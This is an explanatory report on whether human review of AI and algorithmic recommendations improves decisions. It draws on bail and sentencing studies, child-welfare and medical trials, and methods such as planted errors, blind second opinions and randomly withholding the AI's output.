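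In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. According to Jain and colleagues, the analysis also found that the combination is more likely to succeed when people alone outperform the AI, or when the AI handles only part of a task.

The first condition fits the fact-checking experiments well. Jain and colleagues achieved complementarity by giving people only the sentences on which they were more accurate than the AI. The AI outperformed both the cardiologists and the radiologists. The second condition fits Gemini's subtasks less well, but the AI ended up doing nearly the whole task in that case.

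The law students improved considerably with an assistant that was more accurate than they were, so the average does not mean that AI help is usually useless. A meta-analysis of overall performance also does not show how the catch rate changed.

The review by Sánchez is more recent but much narrower. It covers nine main studies, which a single author selected, and it doesn't combine them into one estimate. Sánchez finds good evidence that AI helps clinicians with limited detection tasks, such as spotting growths during a colonoscopy. The evidence for open-ended diagnosis is less encouraging. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those who used GPT-4 and 74% for those who didn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

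Sánchez suggests that the difference comes from how much effort checking takes. A clinician can inspect a highlighted spot on an image in a moment, but checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The default-judgment study fits this idea, and so does the finding that fact-checkers did best with quotations they could read for themselves. It remains a hypothesis because none of these experiments varied how long an answer took to check while keeping the task and the AI the same.

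Sánchez also observes that researchers usually design trials to detect benefit and rarely to detect harm. The aortic stenosis study contained no severe case that the AI missed, and the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning encountered only four wrong diagnoses. Adding more participants would not have fixed either problem.

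## Evidence from courts, public agencies and hospitals

In laboratory studies, researchers choose the cases, know the right answers and can ask participants for an initial answer before showing them the AI's. They can seldom do any of this outside the laboratory. A bail judge usually opens a file that already contains the risk score, so researchers have no initial answer to compare with the final decision. They may learn the right answer months later or never. A judge may also face public anger if someone they release commits a violent crime, while an online participant who makes a mistake loses at most a small bonus.

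Field studies are harder to interpret, but only they can measure whether an AI and its human reviewer change outcomes for defendants, families and patients.

### When the decision hides the answer

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 arrested people before trial, and 14 of the 70 commit a new offence. Those 14 releases look like mistakes. The other 30 are in jail, so nobody learns how many of them would not have offended if released. The decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

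Studying only the 70 released people doesn't solve the problem, because the judge presumably detained the people who seemed most dangerous, perhaps for reasons that no database records. Scoring an algorithm is even harder, because if it would have released 10 of the 30 people the judge detained, its accuracy depends on what those 10 would have done if released.

PBS Wisconsin reported a 2018 case in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a court commissioner had to decide whether to require cash bail from a man who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The commissioner thought it was a close call and followed a risk assessment that recommended releasing him on a promise to return. Two months later the man came to court with no new crimes on record, so the advice looked right. More than two months after that, he failed to return as promised. If the commissioner had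 set bail he couldn't pay, nobody would have seen either result.

Selective labels may also stop judges from improving. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that seeing the correct answer after each case helps people assess both their own accuracy and the AI's. A judge who detains someone unnecessarily never gets that feedback.

### A randomised trial of bail recommendations

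The most informative trial of this kind also took place in Dane County. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 hearings in which a judge chose between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. In about half of the hearings, chosen at random, the judge had a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation.

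The researchers randomised hearings, not judges, so the same judge decided some cases with the recommendation and others without it. They could also calculate the PSA's recommendation for hearings where the judge didn't see it. The table uses counts from the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
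| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond when the PSA recommended it | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but barely changed the overall use of cash bail. It seems to have mainly changed which people got cash bail.

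To judge whether these changes were for the better, the researchers had to define a mistake. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have committed one if given a signature bond. Only false negatives are visible, because of selective labels.

Random assignment provides a way around this. Invented figures show how it works. Suppose each group has 1,000 hearings.

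| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (false negative) | 160 | 150 |
| Signature bond, no new crime (true negative) | 540 | 570 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Because chance decided which hearings went into each group, both should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Everyone in that category is either a true negative or a false positive. If the recommendation leads to 30 more true negatives, it must also lead to 30 fewer false positives:

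change in false positives = −(change in true negatives).

False negatives fell by 10 and false positives by 30, so the recommendation prevented 40 mistakes per 1,000 hearings. The total without the recommendation could be anything from 190 to 460, but the difference is 40 in every case. The experiment therefore identifies the difference in error rates exactly, apart from chance variation, although it can't identify either error rate.

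The argument requires two assumptions besides randomisation. First, the recommendation must affect an arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This would fail if people behaved differently after learning their score. Second, seeing the PSA in one hearing must not influence the judge in the next. If a judge gradually learned to assess cases the way the PSA does, that would affect decisions in both groups, and the trial would understate the PSA's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make the second assumption more plausible.

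In the real data, the judge followed the PSA's recommendation more often when shown it, but the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's total errors, false positives or false negatives. The researchers found the same when they looked separately at men, women, white people and non-white people. They also found no sign that the judge had become better at overruling the PSA when it was wrong.

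### Could the algorithm have done better alone?

The judge made the decision at every hearing in the trial, so the PSA's error rate is harder to compare with the judge's. The comparison depends on the hearings where they disagreed. When the judge gave a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail, the person's later conduct shows which was right. But when the judge imposed cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, nobody knows what the person would have done on a signature bond.

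There were 89 such hearings in the group without the recommendation. The judge was right every time if all 89 people would have committed a new crime, and the PSA was right every time if none would have. With equal weight on both kinds of error, these extremes are 19 percentage points apart. The second group narrows the range to about 15 points, because there the judge imposed cash bail against the PSA's advice only 70 times and more of the outcomes are visible.

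Even this range showed that following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more false positives (unnecessary cash bail) than the judge's decisions did. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of hearings, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Differences in false negatives were generally not significant.

Which of the two is better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate

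total loss = false negatives + ℓ × false positives,

where ℓ is the harm of an unnecessary cash bail relative to that of a release that ends in a new crime. The data clearly favour the judge when ℓ is at least 1.78. They never clearly favour the PSA, at any value between 0.01 and 100. With equal weights (ℓ = 1), the overall comparison for new crime is inconclusive, so the abstract's statement that replacing the judge "yields worse classification performance" is somewhat too strong. For new violent crime, the preprint reports a clear advantage for the judge at any ℓ of 0.35 or more.

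The same method works for any algorithm whose recommendations can be calculated afterwards. The researchers gave Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, the facts that go into the PSA, and it too would have imposed many more unnecessary cash bails. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the researchers used only one prompt and an old model that had much less information about each case than the judge did.

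They also looked for hearings in which the recommendation would be worth showing. The best rule they found showed it only for people with fairly high scores and a warning for violence, and cut the error rate by just one percentage point.

### The full trial and the limits of bail

The published analysis used interim data. These came from the first 12 of the trial's 30 months, according to the March 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the whole trial, with two years of follow-up.

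The PSA again changed decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group committed a new crime before their case ended. The trial also found no significant change in missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail or racial disparities.

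Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high risk scores for missing court did so only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail also seems to have had little effect on behaviour, as the researchers estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

If the second explanation is right, even perfect predictions might have changed little. That explanation also exposes a weakness in how Ben-Michael and colleagues define a mistake. They count cash bail as correct if the person would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if the person would have committed the same crime after paying. They acknowledge that a fuller definition would consider both outcomes, but it would need stronger assumptions.

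Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the PSA when it was available, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments in court. This hardly matters to a county deciding whether to buy the tool, but it makes the trial a less direct test of how judges interpret a score.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reaches a less favorable conclusion about judges. It covers 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where 62 judges always saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain. The judges overruled it in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the people it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

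A judge might overrule an algorithm because the judge has a different view of who is dangerous or wants to release more people. To isolate the first reason, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of people, the researchers ask how often the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again.

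Some of that 80% were in jail, so selective labels are a problem here too. The researchers rely on the court having assigned cases to judges more or less by chance. Suppose that, among people below a certain score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those they release, judges who release 90% see it in 16%, and judges who release 95% see it in 17%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 18%, an estimate of the misconduct rate for the whole group. Repeating this for many scores gives a figure to compare each judge against.

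Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that nearly 70% would have done better by overruling it at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm had similar demographics and experience to the rest, but were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

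These figures depend heavily on the extrapolation. If the researchers had instead assumed the best and then the worst about everyone in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. But their results were similar with several ways of drawing the line, and the line doesn't have to extend far because many judges released nearly everyone at most scores. The method also assumes that judges care only about misconduct. The law in this city requires that, but judges may not always comply.

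The two studies made different comparisons, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding from Dane County that the judge made fewer unnecessary bail decisions than the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the PSA at its own, harsher threshold, while Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness. The PSA might have done better in Dane County if it had recommended cash bail for only 25% of people. The algorithms also differed, and the city had built and tested its own on local defendants.

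Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, which shows that judges noticed the recommendations. But every judge in the city saw them, so the study can't show whether judges made better decisions with them than they would have made alone.

### What happened when courts adopted risk scores

Virginia began using risk scores in the early 2000s for sentencing, a decision in which judges may legitimately consider more than the risk of reoffending. The scores were meant to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the change:

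effect = (change among eligible defendants) − (change among ineligible defendants).

If incarceration fell by five points in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero, because something other than the score presumably caused the fall. Comparing the changes in the two groups is much better than just comparing the years before and after. The estimate can still be wrong if another reform, or a change in the kinds of crime reaching the courts, affected one group more than the other.

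Judges did respond to the scores. Defendants just below the cut-off for an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet overall incarceration for nonviolent crimes stayed the same, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset the shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the version published in 2024, they also report no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

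Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions whose result sounds more encouraging. It is compatible with the earlier finding, because less jail for people with low scores doesn't mean less jail overall. The study also found signs of bias against Black offenders.

Judges' other goals partly explain the disappointing results. Young people reoffend more often, so the algorithm gave them high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with the 15 points expected if judges had fully followed the algorithm. A study that evaluated sentences only by later crimes would count much of this leniency as error, although the judges may have known the risk and decided that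 a 19-year-old deserved another chance.

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compares cases from just before and just after a Texas county introduced a risk assessment for bail all at once. The use of bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. These changes were too sudden for gradual trends to explain, but they could be due to something else the county changed on the same day, since a new score often comes with new paperwork and training.

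A recommendation can also change decisions without giving the judge new information about risk. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who follows one is blamed less if things go badly. Judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations, and this widened the gap in bail decisions between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

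A judge who appears to defer to a recommendation may already be confident that the person is safe to release but afraid of being blamed, and may need only an official document that agrees. The change in the judge's decisions would then look like a response to evidence about risk. To tell whether judges were responding to that evidence or to the cover from blame, a study would have to vary the recommendation separately from the risk score.

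### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate, and since 2016 they have seen a risk score for each one. For some time, a technical fault caused errors in some of the score's inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been.

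Staff changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. This is one of the more encouraging field results on discernment. Nobody had planned the errors or told the staff to look for them.

However, this fault was fairly easy to catch, because staff could look up the family's records themselves and often had the information missing from the score. They would have no such clue if a correctly calculated score missed something unusual about a family. A score also counted as wrong here if it differed from the intended calculation, regardless of what later happened to the child. And the fault didn't affect families at random, so the affected families may have differed from others in ways that influenced the staff.

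### Trials with patients

Hospitals also face selective labels, since doctors don't normally take a biopsy from someone whose scan looks clear. In cancer screening, researchers can partly solve this by following everyone and counting interval cancers, the ones diagnosed between a clear screening and the next appointment.

The MASAI trial in Sweden compared breast screening with and without AI in more than 100,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI rated each mammogram's risk, and most then went to one radiologist while the riskiest went to two. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the number of readings by 44%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in 2026, reporting 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000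 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse.

This is strong evidence for the whole arrangement. It is much weaker evidence about the radiologists' review of the AI, because the AI changed both what they saw and how many of them read each scan. The trial can't show how often a radiologist found a cancer that the AI had rated as low risk.

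*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians recorded their own findings and plans, and a language model from OpenAI, which took part in the study, warned those who had the tool of possible mistakes. This is close to a sequential design in everyday work. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. However, the reviewers had only the written records, and the tool may have improved the notes as well as the care. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

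Adopting AI can also change how well doctors work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. They may have come to depend on the AI, but the patients or the workload may also have changed, and the study had no centres without AI for comparison. If AI use caused the decline, comparing aided with unaided work after adoption will overstate the benefit, because the unaided work has become worse.

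### How this compares with the laboratory

In both field studies and experiments, people respond to an AI's advice without reliably improving on it. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city overruled the algorithm poorly, and participants in experiments switched almost as readily to wrong answers as to right ones. A few judges did beat the algorithm. Some participants in experiments also beat the AI, although few experiments had enough cases per person to identify them.

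The Dane County result is worse than the laboratory average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, also found that people with AI generally did better than people alone, whereas the judge with the PSA did no better than the judge alone. The quality of the advice may explain this difference better than anything about courts. In many experiments the AI was clearly more accurate than the participants, so switching to its answer helped them even if they did so without evaluating it. The PSA had no clear advantage over the judge. The Swedish screening trial, which used a more capable AI, had a much better result.

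Experiments also give participants a single goal and measure the result immediately. Virginia's judges had several goals, and in Dane County even a changed decision rarely changed what the person did next. The response to the scores faded in Virginia and, within two months, in the Texas county. An hour-long experiment would record only the initial response.

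## Testing review in a system already in use

An organisation whose staff already check an AI's output can measure the effect of those checks without waiting for researchers to run a trial. It has real cases, experienced reviewers and a record of every output and decision. But it usually doesn't know the correct answer for each case, and finding out takes time and money.

It isn't clear how many organisations test human review in systems they already use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. It focused on 86 agents in production or pilot use and reports that 74% rely on people to check the output. That figure comes from only 31 respondents, so it represents about 23 agents, and respondents could choose more than one checking method.

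Pan and colleagues asked teams whether they had compared their agent with an alternative that wasn't an agent, such as older software or a human worker, and 38.7% had. How many had compared results with and without the review step is unknown. TinyFish claims in an article that none of the 86 teams had, but Pan and colleagues don't report that finding.

People's own accounts of their checking don't show how many mistakes they find. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked US adults an open question about checking in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 13% said they always do. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, and 11% said they check when something looks suspicious. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who check only what looks suspicious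 may skip output whose errors are hard to spot. Some respondents had also come to trust the AI over time and now checked less.

### A net gain of one

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 5% of them are wrong. Reviewers correct 20 of the 50 wrong outputs, a catch rate of 40%, but they also wrongly overturn 19 of the 950 correct ones, or 2%. The organisation ends up with one more correct output than it would have had without review.

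Review breaks even when

error rate × catch rate = share right × wrongful overturn rate.

Here the left side is 5% × 40% = 2.0% and the right side is 95% × 2% = 1.9%. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a one-point rise in the wrongful overturn rate cancels a 19-point rise in the catch rate. If an update cuts the AI's error rate to 4% and the reviewers' rates stay the same, they will correct 16 of every 1,000 outputs and spoil about 19, so review that had slightly improved the output will make it worse.

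This gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If a missed error does five times as much damage as a wrongful overturn, the 20 corrections prevent as much damage as 100 wrongful overturns would do. Review caused only 19, so it is clearly worthwhile before counting wages.

These reviewers approve 96.1% of outputs. Two other teams could have the same approval rate and very different results.

| | Team in the example | Team that overrides at random | Skilled team |
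|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 20 | 2 | 35 |
| Right outputs overturned | 19 | 37 | 4 |
| Net change in right answers | +1 | −35 | +31 |

A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. If it falls from 96% to 90%, the AI may have got worse, or the reviewers may have become more careful or more erratic.

Review times have the same weakness. Someone who approves an output in eight seconds may be an expert looking at an obvious case or may not have read it. Longer reviews aren't necessarily better, since the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in wrong AI answers after about 20 minutes of research. Review times can still show that no one read the material when they are too short for its length, such as eight seconds for a 55-page court file.

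### Scoring the overrides

Approving an output leaves it unchanged, so only overrides can raise or lower accuracy. To find the net gain in the example, the organisation needs the right answer for only 39 of the 1,000 cases. Scoring overrides therefore takes the least work of the available methods, and regulators already expect much of the record-keeping. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to log each override and the reason for it.

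Thirty-nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, however. The 95% confidence interval for the net effect runs from about 11 right answers lost to 13 gained per 1,000 outputs. With 10,000 outputs and 390 overrides, the margin of error shrinks to about four per 1,000 either way.

Scoring overrides also can't measure the catch rate, because the 30 missed errors are among the 961 approvals that nobody has rechecked. A team that corrected 20 of 20 errors would produce the same list of corrections as a team that corrected 20 of 200.

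Later events sometimes show which decisions were right, but often they come late or cover only some of the cases. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed uses agents to help get insurers' approval for medical care, and it learns about mistakes only through consequences such as financial losses or delays for patients. The decisions themselves can also determine which outcomes are seen, a problem called selective labels. A bank sees repayment only on the loans its reviewers grant, so scoring only the overrides with a known outcome would leave out every case where a reviewer refused a loan that the AI recommended granting.

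When there are no later facts to check an override against, an expert has to judge the case. The expert shouldn't know which answer came from the AI and which from the reviewer, since knowing could easily influence the verdict.

### A second person who hasn't seen the answer

An organisation can estimate how many errors get through review by having a second qualified person decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. This finds AI errors that the first reviewer approved, which scoring only the overrides would miss.

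Reviewing a random sample a second time takes a lot of work and gives an imprecise estimate. A sample of 200 of the 1,000 outputs would contain about ten wrong ones. If the first reviewer had caught four of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 17% to 69%.

The second person also makes mistakes. Suppose this person is right 95% of the time, like the AI, and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with the AI in about 19 of the 200 cases, and the AI would be right in half of those. An organisation that treated the second opinion as the reference answer would count about twice as many AI errors as there were. The organisation would need someone else to settle the disagreements, and even then it wouldn't discover mistakes that the second person and the AI share.

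*Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wrote for EU institutions, recommends a similar arrangement for high-stakes decisions. It asks institutions to have more than one person oversee such decisions independently, record how often they disagree, and set a procedure for breaking ties. It also suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, and including different kinds of outcome in the sample. A log audit is a weaker test if the auditor can see the AI's answer and the first reviewer's approval, and so may defer to both.

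Random sampling matters most where an organisation normally reviews only doubtful cases. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed have a second language model rate its confidence in each output. They send the low-confidence outputs to experts and also check a random share of the others. Without the random checks, no person would see mistakes in outputs that the second model had rated with high confidence.

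### Planting known errors

Natural errors are too rare to measure a catch rate well. For a catch rate c measured on n errors, the approximate 95% margin is

1.96 × √(c(1 − c) ÷ n).

If reviewers catch 40% of 50 errors, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from 26% to 54%. Even this estimate requires verifying all 1,000 outputs to find the 50 errors. If the organisation instead plants 200 errors, it already knows where they are, and the margin falls to about 7 points.

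Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. While screeners look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images, a system called threat image projection occasionally inserts a pre-recorded image of a threat into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the image again with the threat removed. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a set level.

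The most thorough evaluation, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The X-ray machines had no automated explosive detection, so the study is evidence about using planted threats to measure vigilance, not about how people respond to an AI's advice.

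They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. Reliability, in this sense, is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them, as opposed to luck. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 for a rough comparison and 0.8 or more if a low score has consequences for the person. About 100 tests per screener gave 0.7 when the average detection rate was below 90%. If an organisation multiplies the number of tests by k, the reliability r becomes

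k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r),

so 200 tests would raise it from 0.7 to about 0.82.

Most organisations would find these numbers hard to reach. The airport inserted threats into 2.9% of images. At that rate, a reviewer of AI output would have to check about 3,400 items to see 100 planted errors. Scoring a whole team takes far fewer tests per person.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. The average detection rate was 79%, so a screener who scored one standard deviation above average would find about 85%. An earlier study had found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this larger analysis strengthens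 the case for planted tests.

However, screeners detected a larger share of the planted threats than of the real ones. In earlier research at an international airport, screeners judged about a third of the planted images to look unrealistic, and some screeners recognise such images because they look artificial. The detection rate for planted threats is good evidence of which screeners are better at the task, but a screener who finds 90% of planted threats probably finds fewer than 90% of real ones.

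An organisation that plants errors in AI output should expect the same problem. Someone who changes a figure in a correct summary may make it contradict the next sentence, whereas an AI's own mistake often fits the text around it. The size of the error also matters. In the teaching-video study, raters noticed large planted errors more often than small ones. Reusing the AI's own past mistakes is more realistic, but the ones caught in ordinary review tend to be easy to spot. Mistakes found through blind second opinions would make a fairer test.

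Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test. The airport's average detection rate rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. As scores approached the maximum, they became less useful for telling screeners apart. In the first half-year, 93 tests per person were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but in the last half-year it took 189. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate gets close to 90%.

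Planting errors can change how people work. People are more likely to miss things that are rare, and airports insert fictional threats partly to keep screeners alert. The same effect can distort a test of review, because reviewers who see more errors than usual may become better at finding them. Adding 200 planted errors to 1,000 outputs would raise the error rate from 5% to 21%. Planting them at the airport's rate would raise it only to about 8%, but the test would then need nearly 7,000 outputs. Instant feedback can also mislead screeners, who may assume that a bag is safe once the system confirms that its image contains no fictional threat. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend continuing with covert tests.

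The test also has to be safe, so if a reviewer approves a planted error, the organisation must intercept it before anyone acts on it. The EDPS recommends regularly planting anomalies and recording reviewers' accuracy and speed, but only where the exercise won't harm the people affected by the decisions or the reviewers' performance.

Planted errors test only half of the break-even condition, because they don't measure how often reviewers overturn correct outputs. A reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The airport's system couldn't produce a usable false-alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for other reasons, such as oversized bottles. An organisation that plants errors should also check whether its reviewers' overrides were right. In the example, the uncertainty is larger for the 19 wrongful overturns than for the 20 corrections, so planting thousands more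 errors would still not show whether review helps.

### Withholding the AI's output at random

An organisation can also hide the AI's output in a random share of cases and let reviewers decide alone. The Dane County trial did this with bail recommendations. The comparison shows how seeing the AI's output changes people's decisions, which none of the other methods can show. If reviewers working alone avoid 70% of the AI's mistakes but catch only 40% when they can see its answers, they have the knowledge to catch more, and something about seeing the answers is stopping them. If they avoid only 40% working alone, they probably need more expertise or better information.

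The main difficulty is the number of cases needed. Suppose reviewers are right 95% of the time without the AI's output and 97% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an organisation would need about 1,500 cases with the output and 1,500 without, all with known right answers. Reviewers also work more slowly without the output, and the people whose cases they decide may miss out on better decisions. The organisation can limit this harm by showing reviewers the AI's answer after they record their own, then letting them revise theirs.

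Withholding the AI's output in randomly chosen cases every few months could show whether reviewers are losing skill, as may have happened to the Polish colonoscopy doctors. EDPS suggests periodically testing how people decide without the system, though it doesn't mention choosing the cases at random. Without random selection, a manager might withhold the output in unusually easy cases and conclude that nobody needs the AI.

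Even randomly withholding the AI's output can give misleading results, because reviewers notice that it is missing and may take extra care. Their unaided answers may also reflect habits they picked up from the AI, as with the participants who drifted towards dengue diagnoses.

None of this requires letting outputs through unreviewed, because the organisation can use the AI's recorded answers to calculate how accurate decisions would have been without review. To measure effects on delays, complaints or appeals, it would have to skip review in randomly chosen cases. That is reasonable only where a wrong output does little harm and the law doesn't require a person to consider every case.

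### Auditing shared mistakes

A hospital can run a related test before it starts using a model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes recording what a clinician would decide without the model, running a fixed version of the model on the same information, and scoring both against a reference answer chosen in advance.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
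| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, or about seven. Both are actually wrong in 15, 2.1 times as many, so they make errors on the same patients more often than chance would predict.

The table also gives a rough upper limit on how many of the model's errors review can catch. Clinicians working alone are right in 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, so if they always kept their right answers after seeing the model's, they would catch 80% of its errors. If the same clinicians later caught only 40%, the cases that both they and the model get wrong would explain only part of the shortfall. The audit can't show how people will behave once they see the model's answers, so Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating it with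 clinicians using the model.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital set a limit in advance, for example rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. This seems too strict, because hard cases are hard for almost everyone and some overlap beyond chance is nearly inevitable. They cite an experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than expected by chance. The model in their example would fail the test even though it was right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician got wrong. The number of shared errors that could seriously harm a patient seems a better basis for the decision, and they propose a separate, tighter limit for those errors.

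The test also needs more data than most hospitals could collect. By the paper's calculation, a clinician and model whose errors were unrelated would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Someone has to establish the right answer for every case. If errors cause serious harm in about 1% of patients, 1,000 cases would contain only about ten such errors.

Under the proposal, a second clinician independently decides each case on which the first clinician and the model disagree. In the example that would be 140 of the 1,000 cases, a large but perhaps manageable workload. Hospitals would then repeat the audit on samples from everyday practice and after any major update, because a new version could be more accurate on average yet make more errors on the cases that clinicians also get wrong. The idea is untested so far, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital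 that has published such a table for its own patients.

### What regulators count as meaningful involvement

Regulators have mostly defined good review by its conditions and not by its results. Under UK data protection law, a significant decision about a person counts as solely automated, and is subject to extra restrictions and safeguards, if it involved no meaningful human involvement. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March 2026, the person involved should:

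- review the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

Human review has to happen for every decision, before the organisation applies it. Spot checks aren't enough, because they would miss some people's cases. For the same reason, reviewing a random sample can't legally replace reviewing every decision, though a random sample is a good way to measure review.

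The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) puts more weight on what reviewers know. In its example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as underperforming for clocking in late, when a person could quickly see that the worker had been at the dentist. A reviewer who has only the algorithm's data can't catch that kind of mistake. Planted errors should therefore include some where the output follows correctly from the data but is still wrong.

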